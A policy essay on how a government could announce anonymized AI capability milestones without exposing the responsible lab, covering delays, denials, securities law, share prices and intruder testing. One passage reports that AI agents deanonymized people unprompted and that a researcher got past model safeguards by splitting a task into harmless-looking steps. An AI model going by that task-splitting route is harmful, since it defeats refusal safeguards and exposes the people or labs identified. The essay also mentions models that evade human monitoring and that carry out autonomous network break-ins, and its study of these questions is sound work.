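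Delaying publication until several labs have reached a milestone raises the probability that any given lab is among them. With four equally likely labs, that probability is 25 percent when one lab has reached the milestone, 50 percent when two have and 75 percent when three have. The delay may appeal to a lab that wants to hide its lead, but it will not appeal to one that wants to hide the capability itself.

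Delaying publication protects labs less when their chances of being first are unequal. The next table again uses labs A to D, whose chances of being first are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. It assumes that once one lab has reached the milestone, the others' chances of being next stay in the same proportions.

| Lab | Has reached it, if the government announces the first lab | If it waits for the second | If it waits for the third |
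|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| B | 30% | 61% | 87% |
| C | 20% | 44% | 76% |
| D | 10% | 23% | 45% |

An immediate announcement keeps every lab within the 50 percent ceiling. Waiting until a second lab reaches the milestone puts A and B above it, and waiting for a third puts C above it too. The probability that A was *first* stays at 40 percent in all three cases.

The labs also learn more than the public. If A reports a milestone in March and the government publishes nothing, A can infer that no other lab has reported it. If the government then announces the milestone in June, A knows that its lead lasted three months. If B reported it the day before the announcement, B knows that another lab reported it first. Outsiders can use the same date to look for a lab that has just finished a new model, so the rule exposes the second lab to the timing attack instead of the first. Publishing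 in batches would make these inferences less precise but delay publication further.

How long the government would wait depends on how closely the labs follow each other. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. The AI agent starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database in 32 steps, according to The Decoder. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and by the end of the month AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3.

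A slightly harder milestone would have delayed publication for longer. In AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no other model had completed. A government using that simulation as its milestone would still have been waiting for a second lab to complete it. The definition of a milestone can therefore affect the delay as much as the publication rule does.

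Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that have led since then did so for a median of about seven weeks, and none for more than 98 days. But a lab can lead for longer than any one of its models, because its next model often takes over the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, for example, led consecutively for a total of 194 days.

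The table shows how long other labs took to match five leading models, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates. A score within half a point counts as a match.

| Leading model | Released | Second lab to match it | Third lab to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | Google, 103 days | Anthropic, 109 days |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | OpenAI, 23 days | Anthropic, 79 days |
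| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Anthropic, 56 days | Google, 70 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Anthropic, 84 days | None by mid-June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Anthropic, 47 days | None by mid-June |

The second lab took between 3 and 15 weeks to catch up, with a median of 8. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about 1.4-fold in eight weeks, so the second-lab rule would make published information roughly as out of date as a random delay of up to four months would. In the three cases where a third lab had caught up by mid-June, it took between 10 and 16 weeks. The table includes only three companies.

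These are release dates, but a government would count from the day a lab reached the milestone internally, and the gaps between labs could be shorter or longer by that measure. A lab might hold back a finished model for months, as Anthropic did with general access to Mythos, while a rival releases a weaker one immediately. A general index also provides little information about an unusual skill that only one lab is trying to develop.

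The most serious problem is that the rule sets no limit on the delay. If one lab automated its research and pulled far ahead, the second might take a year to catch up, so the delay would be longest for the lead that the public had most reason to know about. The government could publish after three months at the latest, even if no second lab had reached the milestone. In the table, that limit would have shortened only one delay, the 103 days Google took to match GPT-5. The government would then have to write "at least one developer" every time, because switching between "one" and "two" would reveal whether the leader was still alone.

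### How an annual report compares

California reports incidents in yearly batches. If a government published milestones that way, readers could use timing to distinguish two labs with dates two months apart in 17 percent of cases. The mean delay would be six months, and time horizons grow 3.2-fold in that period at METR's rate. A milestone from early January would be published almost a year later, after a tenfold increase. If officials took another three months to write the report, the mean delay would rise to nine months and the growth to 5.7-fold. The extra delay would add no protection, because readers could subtract it.

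Publishing yearly would also achieve much of what the second-lab rule does. If a rival typically follows after eight weeks, a second lab would have reached about 85 percent of the milestones by the time the report came out. The leader would usually have lost its lead by then, and any given lab would be more likely to have the capability.

That timetable could suit a legislator who is planning next year's budget. The Federal Reserve names its borrowers after two years, but time horizons could grow roughly a hundredfold in that time, so a delay that long makes sense only for the lab's name. Even with an annual report, half the milestones would be more than six months old when published, and a hospital could learn about a capability after attackers had already downloaded a model that has it.

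## Denials, announcements and markets after publication

A government statement may become easier to trace to a lab in the week after publication, because labs that have not reached the milestone can say so. Each credible denial shifts suspicion onto the labs that have kept quiet. In the example of labs A to D, credible denials by B and C would raise an outside reader's probability that A reached the milestone from 40 to 80 percent.

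| Labs that have denied it | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| B | 57% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 2.6 |
| B and C | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 1.6 |
| B, C and D | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Denials can help identify the lab even if readers don't fully trust them. Suppose a lab that hasn't reached the milestone denies it 80 percent of the time, and a lab that has reached it falsely denies it 20 percent of the time. If B and C deny it while A and D stay silent, A's probability still rises to 75 percent.

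Each denial also gives the remaining labs more reason to issue one. Suppose every innocent lab denies reaching the milestone once readers think it more than 25 percent likely to be responsible. B starts at 30 percent and issues a denial, which raises C from 20 percent to 29, so C issues one too. D then rises only to 20 percent and doesn't respond. If the threshold were 15 percent, D would also issue a denial, and A would be the only lab that hadn't.

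### When silence becomes an admission

Economists have a theory of when people who could clear themselves will do so. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or state a minimum, such as "at least six", but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would earn more by saying "at least seven", so buyers conclude that "at least six" means exactly six and that silence means the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

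In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product. If communication is free and the buyer can detect omissions, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

A lab that lacks a dangerous capability has a reason to say so, because lacking it is good news. A lab that has the capability can't say the same without lying, so observers come to infer from a lab's silence that it has the capability. How far this reasoning applies to frontier labs depends on four conditions.

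| Condition in the theory | Would it hold for frontier labs? |
|---|---|
| Speaking costs nothing | Not if a denial tells customers and recruits that the lab is behind |
| Nobody can lie successfully | Partly, since the government knows the truth but may be unable to say it |
| Readers know that the lab knows | Not if the lab has never tested its model for the capability |
| Readers notice silence | Yes, because a reporter can call every candidate in a morning |

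If lab A falsely denies reaching the milestone, the government can't publicly contradict it without identifying it, so the promise of anonymity protects a lab that lies. The government could still penalize A privately, and A might later expose itself by publishing dated test results.

Labs may also stay silent because they don't know how people will react. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) analyse disclosure by someone unsure what the audience wants. News that a lab has automated most of its research might delight investors and alarm regulators, and a denial might do the opposite. A cautious lab could prefer to say nothing whether or not it reached the milestone, which would make its silence much less informative. Bond and Zeng also cite a finding that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them, while fairly good restaurants do, to stand out from worse ones. A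 lab with a strong reputation for safety might likewise see no need to deny anything.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then tried to guess it. The sender earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, senders with a 5 show it, which makes a 4 the best number that anyone might be hiding, so senders with a 4 show it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number until only a 1 is worth hiding. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would respond to silence by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers, when the right answer is 1.

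Senders in the game showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number. Senders seemed to understand this, since they predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more.

Feedback matters for a government that plans to publish regularly. Most readers of the first statement might make little of A's silence. But technology reporters and rival labs would get feedback whenever a lab's name eventually came out, and by the fifth statement they would probably interpret silence much as Grossman's buyers interpret an unlabelled box.

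### A shared rule of silence

Labs could prevent this by all refusing to comment on any milestone statement, whether or not they reached the milestone. American intelligence agencies have done the same since the 1970s, when the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The answer is useful only if the agency also gives it when it has nothing to hide. If all four labs refuse to comment every time, their silence is equally likely whichever lab is responsible, so the probability that it is lab A stays at 40 percent.

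The rule would have to cover indirect denials too. If B states in a safety report a week after the announcement that none of its models, including internal ones, can do what the government described, it has denied reaching the milestone without mentioning the government. Labs can't stop publishing such reports, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model. They could limit each report to the model they are releasing, so that it doesn't reveal what their internal models can do.

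Every lab would like the others to keep the rule while it clears its own name. Suppose a denial today would save B an amount s in lost business, and the rule is worth v to B at each later milestone, because B might be responsible for one of them. If one denial would end the rule for everybody, and B cares δ times as much about each milestone as about the one before it, B does better to stay silent when

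s < v × δ/(1 − δ)

When δ is 0.8, the right-hand side is 4v, so B keeps quiet if v, the value of the rule to B each time, is more than a quarter of s. A lab that never expects to be first has little reason to cooperate because its v is close to zero. But readers rarely suspect such a lab, so it also has little to gain from a denial.

The government could strengthen the incentive by withdrawing anonymity from any lab that breaks the rule. A lab that denied one milestone would then be named when it reached the next. This threat would work best on the leading labs, but it would not deter a company such as Nvidia, which signed the September accord but is an unlikely candidate for most milestones.

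### Whether American law could require silence

A law banning labs from denying that they had reached a milestone would restrict speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow. The closest precedent is *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld limits on what Twitter could publish about secret government demands for its users' data. Twitter wanted to report how many demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI determined that the numbers were classified and that publishing them would harm national security, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023).

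Federal law lets companies report national security demands for customer records only in wide bands. One option in the statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, is to count national security letters, one type of demand, in bands of 1,000, starting with 0–999. Because the lowest band includes zero, a company that has received no letters looks the same as one that has received some, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) points out. Twitter had asked to use narrower bands, such as 1–99. The legal limit therefore has the same effect as an agreement among companies to refuse comment.

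This ruling would give a publishing body only limited support. The court warned that the government cannot "fend off every First Amendment challenge by invoking national security" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Twitter's numbers also described the government's own secret investigations, whereas a lab that denies a milestone is describing its own models. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), when it held that Florida could not permanently forbid a reporter to disclose his own grand jury testimony about facts he had known before he testified.

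The government's purpose would also matter, because national security covers protecting a lab from foreign spies but not protecting its reputation. Courts would be most likely to uphold a ban if the result itself were classified, as might happen under the secret cyber threshold in the June 2026 executive order. Even then, a ban would trouble civil liberties groups. EFF, a digital rights organization, called the Twitter decision dangerous and warned that it could encourage wider censorship of companies that never chose to take part in an investigation.

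A contract is more promising than a ban. When a lab signs a testing agreement, CAISI could ask it to promise not to comment on published milestones if the other labs promise the same. Because the labs would have accepted the restriction voluntarily, a constitutional challenge would be much harder. The promise would bind only the labs that signed, so Meta could still deny reaching a milestone that the government learned about from another source, such as an incident report.

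The contract would need exceptions for employees. California's SB 53 prohibits labs from using rules or contracts to stop safety staff from telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a substantial danger to the public. Federal securities rules also prohibit companies from impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither protection generally covers talking to the press, so a promise not to comment in public is compatible with both if it plainly allows these reports.

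### What listed labs owe their investors

Investors complicate the rule more than they would have a year ago, because six of the nine companies in the earlier table are now publicly traded. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were already listed. SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

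OpenAI is the most important exception. Kitson (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, that the company's president expected it to be ready to list in 2027. By 1 December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). SSI and Thinking Machines do not appear to have listed either.

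American companies don't have to publish every important fact as soon as they learn it, but they may not mislead investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of a manufacturer, Basic, that had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The court treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence, which is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. But it observed that "no comment" could amount to an admission if a company truthfully denied rumours whenever there were no talks and declined to comment only when there were. Labs would have the same problem with milestones, and a listed lab can lawfully avoid it by always refusing to comment.

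Other duties are harder to reconcile with silence. Nasdaq tells its listed companies that it may be appropriate to deny false rumours that affect their share price, but a shared rule of silence would forbid such denials. Companies must also disclose important risks and developments in their regular reports. A company selling new shares has the strictest duties, since its prospectus may not omit facts that would matter to a buyer. If OpenAI reached a major milestone during its listing next year, its lawyers might insist on disclosing this regardless of any agreement with the government.

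Securities law also makes denials more believable, because investors can sue a listed lab that lies about a milestone. The fraud rules cover private share sales too, such as OpenAI's. A denial from Anthropic is therefore more believable now than it was before November, and readers have more reason to wonder about a lab that declines to issue one.

### Milestones that labs announce themselves

Sometimes the lab responsible for a milestone wants the credit. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that no algorithm can solve a logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published its own that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal model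 had found the main algorithm on 16 October.

If the government had announced on 20 October that "an AI developer's internal system has refuted a central hypothesis of computer science", the anonymity would have lasted less than a week and protected nobody, since both labs were keen to publish. Readers might never have learned which lab the government meant, but few would have cared once both labs had published their proofs.

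Labs also announce things they would rather not discuss when they expect the news to come out anyway. In June 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had confidentially applied to list its shares, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). A lab that expects reporters to identify it after a government statement could likewise announce the news first, so that it can choose the wording and timing.

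Anonymity therefore matters for milestones that the responsible lab would want to hide. The table gives a rough guess at which these are.

| Milestone | Likely choice of the lab | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a famous conjecture | Announce at once | Prestige, with little danger |
| Finding serious software flaws | Announce after warning defenders | Prestige, and a need for outside help |
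| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Disclose on release, with safeguards | Customers and regulators will ask |
| Automating most AI research | Hide, or describe vaguely | Rivals could copy it and regulators could intervene |
| Evading human monitoring | Hide until fixed | Embarrassment and legal risk |

Labs have already spoken publicly about the kind of risk in the biological example. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were treating new models as potentially dangerous in biology, but they did so at launch, when they could also describe the safeguards. If a lab never intended to sell a model with the same capability, it would have no launch at which to disclose it. A promise of anonymity would therefore do most to encourage reporting on internal models and the automation of research.

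When nobody claims a milestone, suspicion can also shift from labs that usually announce their successes to labs that rarely do, whether or not the quieter labs reached it. Suppose lab A would claim a milestone within a month 80 percent of the time if it were responsible, and the other labs would do so only 30 percent of the time. If a month passes without a claim, the probability that A was responsible falls from 40 percent to 16 percent, while lab B's rises from 30 percent to 42 percent.

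A lab might hint that it had reached a milestone when it hadn't, if investors would reward it for being the unnamed developer. The government could not correct the hint without revealing that the lab was not the developer. Securities law discourages outright lies, but it is hard to sue a chief executive who only declines to comment.

### What share prices can reveal

Traders who suspect a particular lab can profit by buying or selling its shares, and the share price then reflects some of what they know. The best-known example followed the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's main contractors were four listed companies. Maloney and Mulherin (2003) found that shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by almost 12 percent that day, while shares in the other three fell by 2 to 3 percent. A presidential commission reported in June, more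 than four months later, that a seal in Thiokol's booster had failed.

The case is famous because the market was right, so it is weak evidence of how often markets are right. A rough calculation suggests that share prices would be a poor guide to whether a lab has reached a milestone. Suppose reaching it makes a lab worth 10 percent more, and the announcement raises the probability that A has reached it from 10 to 40 percent. A's shares should rise by 10 percent of 30 points, or 3 percent. If people who knew that A had reached it bought shares until the price reflected certainty, the rise would be 9 percent. But if the shares often move 3 percent in a day for unrelated reasons, someone who infers the probability from one day's price change could be wrong by 30 points.

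Prices would be more informative about some labs than others. AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business, so a major milestone could change its value substantially. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so the effect of the same milestone might be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in its share price. OpenAI has no listed shares, so traders who suspected it had reached the milestone would have to buy shares in Microsoft, which owns part of it.

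A prediction market would give a more direct estimate of which lab reached the milestone. Traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if B is the lab, and a price of 60 cents would mean they think this is about 60 percent likely. Someone has to settle the contract, and if the government never names the lab, traders may wait years for proof. These markets can also be small enough for one employee with inside knowledge to move the price, or for someone to deliberately push it towards the wrong lab. Nobody appears to have used a prediction market to identify the lab behind a government statement, so there is no record of how accurate one would be.

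### Labs that readers wrongly blame

Anonymity protects the responsible lab by spreading suspicion over the innocent ones. If readers' probabilities are accurate, the share of suspicion that falls on innocent labs is on average

1 − Σpᵢ²

Suppose the probabilities that labs A, B, C and D reached the milestone are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. An observer who picks a lab at random according to those probabilities has a 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 70 percent, chance of being wrong. After B and C deny responsibility, that chance falls to 32 percent. Denials therefore help the other labs but hurt the one the government promised to protect. A rule against denials would help protect that lab, but its rivals would remain under suspicion for the sake of its secret.

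That cost can persist after investors learn of the mistake. In September 2008, an old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and investors took it for news. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) reports that the shares lost as much as 76 percent of their value within minutes. They recovered once investors realized the error but still closed 11 percent down, and took about a week to return to normal. United could deny the story immediately, but a lab that had promised silence would have to leave a false story uncorrected.

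The government can't clear labs that the press wrongly names without helping to identify the right one. If it corrected a newspaper that named lab C but stayed silent when another named lab A, readers would take the silence as confirmation. It has to refuse to comment as consistently as the labs do. It could give a wrongly named lab a confidential letter to show to a worried customer or insurer, but each letter works like a private denial, and a lab that couldn't produce one would appear to have reached the milestone.

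A lawsuit wouldn't help much either. A lab that sues a newspaper for calling it responsible breaks the rule, because the suit is itself a denial. A prominent company would normally also have to prove that the newspaper knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. An article that calls a lab "the most likely candidate" may be accurate even if the lab is innocent.

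## Choosing a form of publication and testing it

The publishing body can't change what it wrote once labs start claiming or denying a milestone, so it has to protect the lab beforehand by choosing a suitable form of publication and checking how much outsiders could work out from the text. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), which guides British government statisticians, says an office should find out why people want the information and what they will do with it before looking for risks. A hospital deciding how often to patch its computers needs a different announcement from a voter who wants to know which company to question.

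### Six forms of publication

| Form | What the public learns | How soon | Who could identify the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about the frontier, with no actor | The ability exists | Days, or the next fixed date | Most readers, if one lab is far ahead |
| Capability band | Roughly how strong the ability is | The same | The same, but later test scores help less |
| Count of labs | How far the ability has spread | Often after several labs have it | Rivals; everyone, if the count includes every lab |
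| Industry-wide average | How fast the industry is changing | Quarterly or yearly | Few people, though rivals may estimate a large lab's figure |
| Named report with consent | What the lab can do and whom to question | When the lab agrees | Everyone |
| Confidential named report, with a general warning | What to do, but not exactly why | Days | Officials and anyone they tell |

A statement about the frontier might read, "AI systems can now break into well-defended company networks without human help." Readers can't tell from this whether one lab has the ability or several do. If they think one lab and two labs are equally likely, then in the example of labs A to D, the probability that A is the only lab with the ability falls from 40 percent to 20. But the probability that A has it at all rises to 56 percent, because if there are two labs, A is probably one of them. Like waiting for a second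 lab, this form is better at hiding that a lab is ahead than at hiding that it has the ability.

A capability band replaces a score with a level that the government defined in advance, such as "tasks that take an expert between 8 and 40 hours". At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier would take about eight months to cross that band. If a second lab follows the leader after eight weeks, the leader is alone in the band for about the first fifth of that time, which is when the government would announce that a lab had entered it. Bands help prevent readers from matching a score to a later product launch, but they don't hide which lab entered first.

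A count of the labs that have reached a milestone shows whether restricting one company would still achieve anything. With five labs, suppression rules allow a government to publish few such counts, so they work best for older milestones that most labs have passed.

Averages have similar limits. The Government Analysis Function notes that Britain's Statistics of Trade Act 1947 requires any business statistic to draw on at least five returns, so an average of five labs would break that rule if one lab didn't reply. Chan and colleagues warn that labs may define the same activity differently. If one lab counts generating training data as research and another counts it as production, the average of their research spending means very little.

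With a lab's consent, the government can publish everything, and the lab can ask for a delay as a condition. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs could tell regulators which family an internal model belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. Similarly, when a lab reports a milestone, it could agree that the government may name the lab on the day the model is released.

In the last form, officials receive the full report, including the lab's name, and the public receives only advice, such as "Install security updates within two days, because automated attacks are improving." This form reveals the least about the lab, but outsiders can't check the claim behind the advice, and a hospital manager with a tight budget may ignore advice that comes without supporting evidence.

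A government can combine these forms. A sensible default would be a confidential report that names the lab, an immediate private warning to the most exposed organizations, and a statement on a fixed date that describes the frontier in bands. Counts and averages could follow once they no longer identify any lab.

### Adding up secret numbers

Calculating an average normally requires someone to collect each lab's figure, and labs may not want to give theirs to a government that could leak it. Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result without showing anyone their inputs. The simplest version adds up numbers.

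The three labs in the earlier example give 60, 30 and 10 units of computing power to AI systems that do AI research. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,387 becomes 387.

1. Each lab splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of their sum give its number. Lab A splits 60 into 412, 733 and 915, which add up to 2,060.
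2. Each lab keeps one share and privately sends one to each of the others.
3. Each lab adds up the three shares it now holds and sends the result to the government.
4. The government adds up the three results.

| Lab | Secret number | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 412 | 733 | 915 |
| B | 30 | 105 | 288 | 637 |
| C | 10 | 870 | 541 | 599 |
| Sum, last three digits | 100 | 387 | 562 | 151 |

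The results 387, 562 and 151 add up to 1,100, so the government learns that the total is 100. It can't learn more, because any three secret numbers with that total could have produced the same three results. Before the government publishes the total, B has seen only one random share of A's number, from which it can learn nothing about that number.

Once B sees the total, however, it can subtract its own figure to narrow down A's, just as it could if a trusted official had done the sum. The method hides the inputs from the collector but doesn't prevent others from inferring information about them from the result, so the publishing body would still need its suppression rules.

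Each lab would enter 1 if it had reached the milestone and 0 if it had not, and the total would carry the same risks as any other small count. More elaborate protocols can apply a suppression rule first, such as showing the total only if it is at least three, but then even the government would get no early warning.

The arithmetic also doesn't verify the inputs. Lab A could enter 10 instead of 60, and nobody would notice unless an auditor compared the entry with A's records. The larger problem is that officials wouldn't know which lab to inspect. Secure computation is useful for background figures that labs would otherwise refuse to share, but reports of dangerous capabilities need to tell officials which lab is involved.

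### The motivated intruder test

Officials may choose the form carefully and still overlook a clue in the text. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a test for this in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* It asks organizations to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify somebody in anonymized data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will ask people for more information. The ICO's examples of intruders include investigative journalists and industrial spies, and its list of likely sources now includes AI chatbots.

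The ICO's guidance protects people rather than companies, and one part of it would need changing for labs. It requires the guesser to be reasonably certain before it treats a guess as a disclosure, so an educated guess doesn't count even if it turns out to be right. But investors may trade when they are only 60 percent sure which lab it is, so a test for milestones has to record how confident the guessers are as well as whether they are right.

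Statisticians have used intruder testing on real data before publishing it. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test in which 18 people with security clearance each spent about three and a half hours trying to identify real people in draft census tables. They made more than 50 claims and rated their confidence in each. Claims made with 60 to 79 percent confidence were right 67 percent of the time, compared with only 47 percent for claims made with higher confidence, though the samples were small. The statistics office used the results to decide which tables to review before release.

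Personal knowledge mattered far more than searching. All but one of the claims in the 2011 test concerned people the testers knew, and the one claim that linked public information to the tables was wrong. In a later test on the 2021 census, 30 staff made 81 claims, 59 of them about friends or family, and 40 of the 81 were correct. A panel of strangers would therefore probably underestimate what somebody with friends at a lab could work out. The publishing body should include former lab employees on its test panel, or at least people who have covered the industry for years.

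The summary of the 2021 test comes from *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the team's own, much larger test from this autumn. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized search records with rival search engines. Six testers, helped by AI, looked for the records of 98,501 named people and found 0.094 percent of them, below the limit of 0.47 percent set in advance. Each verified match took about three hours and cost about €105. Alphabet paid for the study and checked the matches, but it did not design the test or choose the attacks.

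Evidence of this kind can also help a government defend a decision to withhold details. Tudor and colleagues recount that Britain's Department of Health refused to release small counts of abortions and lost in the High Court in 2011, largely because it couldn't show that anyone would identify the individuals in practice.

### Running the test on a draft

Each tester first reads a bare statement, such as "An AI developer has reached a new cyber milestone", searches public sources, and gives a probability for every candidate lab and for "another lab". The last option keeps testers from ruling out an outsider such as Xiaomi because it isn't on the list. The tester then reads the government's draft, searches again, and gives new probabilities with reasons. The change in the probabilities measures how much the draft's details reveal about which lab it was.

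According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 use a similar comparison for personal data. An assessor asks whether an inference about a person still works without that person's data.

AI agents make good testers because they are cheap and each new run starts with no memory of earlier drafts, whereas a person who has read a revealing first draft can't fairly judge the second. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per attempt, so 100 runs at that rate would cost $100 to $400. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents given very sparse clues about Netflix subscribers identified 79.2 percent of them, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method. The agents sometimes identified people without being asked, so a reader who only asks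 a chatbot to explain the government's announcement might also get a lab's name.

Agents can also refuse to identify a source. Lermen and colleagues' agent refused or declined to guess for 22 of 33 interviews with scientists. A refusal doesn't show that a draft is safe, because an intruder may find a way around it. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks, and linked 6 of 24 interviews to particular scientific works. The publishing body should split the job in the same way when it tests a draft, or use a model without those safeguards.

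Running the agents through a lab's own service would be a mistake. A civil servant who asked Claude or ChatGPT which lab the draft described would send the draft to one of the candidate labs, and searching Google for its key phrases would send those phrases to another. The safest arrangement is to run an open-weight model on government computers, with relevant public web pages that officials had saved in advance. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the test would slightly underestimate what a well-equipped reader could do.

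#### Who runs it, and what the testers know

The ICO allows an organization to run the test itself, hire outsiders, or do both. For milestones, a separate unit with security clearance should run it, since the people who wrote the draft know which lab it describes and will find their own wording harmless. One or two officials outside the panel should know the lab's name and check the results against it. Staff of the candidate labs should not take part. The unit can instead use the panel's answers to calculate what each rival lab would conclude.

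The testers will learn something about the milestone from the draft, so they have to keep what they learn secret. In the 2011 census test, they signed confidentiality declarations and used one laptop for the data and another for the internet. The organizers locked away their notes. For milestones, the unit should also mix the real draft with four or five invented ones about other fields and labs. If the unit runs a session every quarter, whether or not a lab has reported anything, the panel won't be able to tell from the invitation or the drafts that something has happened. The unit should clearly label each invented draft in the files, because a leaked one could start a false rumour about a real company.

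#### Whether the test can find anything

A draft may pass because it is safe or because the testers are bad at identifying the lab. Brännvall and colleagues argue that anyone relying on such a test should first validate it on cases with known answers and report the smallest leak it can detect. For example, the unit could write an invented draft containing a detail that should favour one lab by about 3 to 1, and see whether the panel notices. It could also use real cases, such as the anonymous launch of Hunter Alpha, provided that the answers are new to the testers and their AI models.

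The number of testers limits how small an effect the test can detect. If the change in people's estimates for a lab has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change among 20 testers has a standard error of 15/√20, or 3.4 points, so an average change below about 7 points could be chance. With 80 testers, the limit falls to about 3.5 points. Extra runs of the same AI model also lower this limit, but they all share that model's blind spots, so it is worth using people and several different models.

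#### What result should stop publication

The publishing body should set its limits before it sees the results, as d'Entremont and colleagues did. Three limits would cover the main risks:

- Outside readers' average probability for any lab exceeds 50 percent.
- The draft's details shift the odds between any two labs by more than 1.5 to 1.
- Any one tester finds a public document that settles the matter, whatever the average.

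The last limit matters because one good reporter is enough to identify the lab. Averaging the results of people who hadn't heard of PG&E's affidavit would not have shown the risk it posed. These limits have to apply to every candidate lab.

If the draft breaks a limit but the bare statement doesn't, officials can remove details and test again. If the bare statement already puts one lab above 50 percent, rewriting won't help, and the government must ask the lab for consent, issue only general advice, or publish anyway.

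### A worked case

In this invented case, readers think a new cyber milestone has a 40 percent chance of coming from lab A, 30 percent from B, 20 percent from C and 10 percent from D. On 9 February 2027, C confidentially reports that its staff began using a new internal model on 18 January. In tests, the model broke into a simulated power company's control network without human help in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed 33 of the 40 tasks in C's own cyber test. C plans a limited release in the summer.

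Within three days, officials tell the agency responsible for energy security, which privately warns grid operators without naming C. Meanwhile a civil servant writes a first draft for the public:

> In January 2027, an AI developer's internal model broke into a simulated power company's control network without human help. It completed 33 of the 40 tasks in the developer's cyber test. The developer plans a limited release this summer.

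The draft leaves out the names of C and its model. The unit runs an AI agent on the draft 100 times, and on average the agent assigns an 82 percent probability to C being the lab described. The agent's stated reasons show which details pointed to C.

| Detail in the first draft | Public clue | Ratio in C's favour | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A newspaper reported C's new model that month | 2 to 1 | "By March 2027" |
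| Power company's control network | C advertised for control-system engineers | 2 to 1 | "Networks that run essential services" |
| A test of 40 tasks | C's last safety report mentioned one | 3 to 1 | Removed |
| Limited release this summer | C's chief executive hinted at one | 1.5 to 1 | Removed |
| A score of 33 | None yet, but C may publish it at launch | 1 to 1 | "In most attempts", about the break-in |

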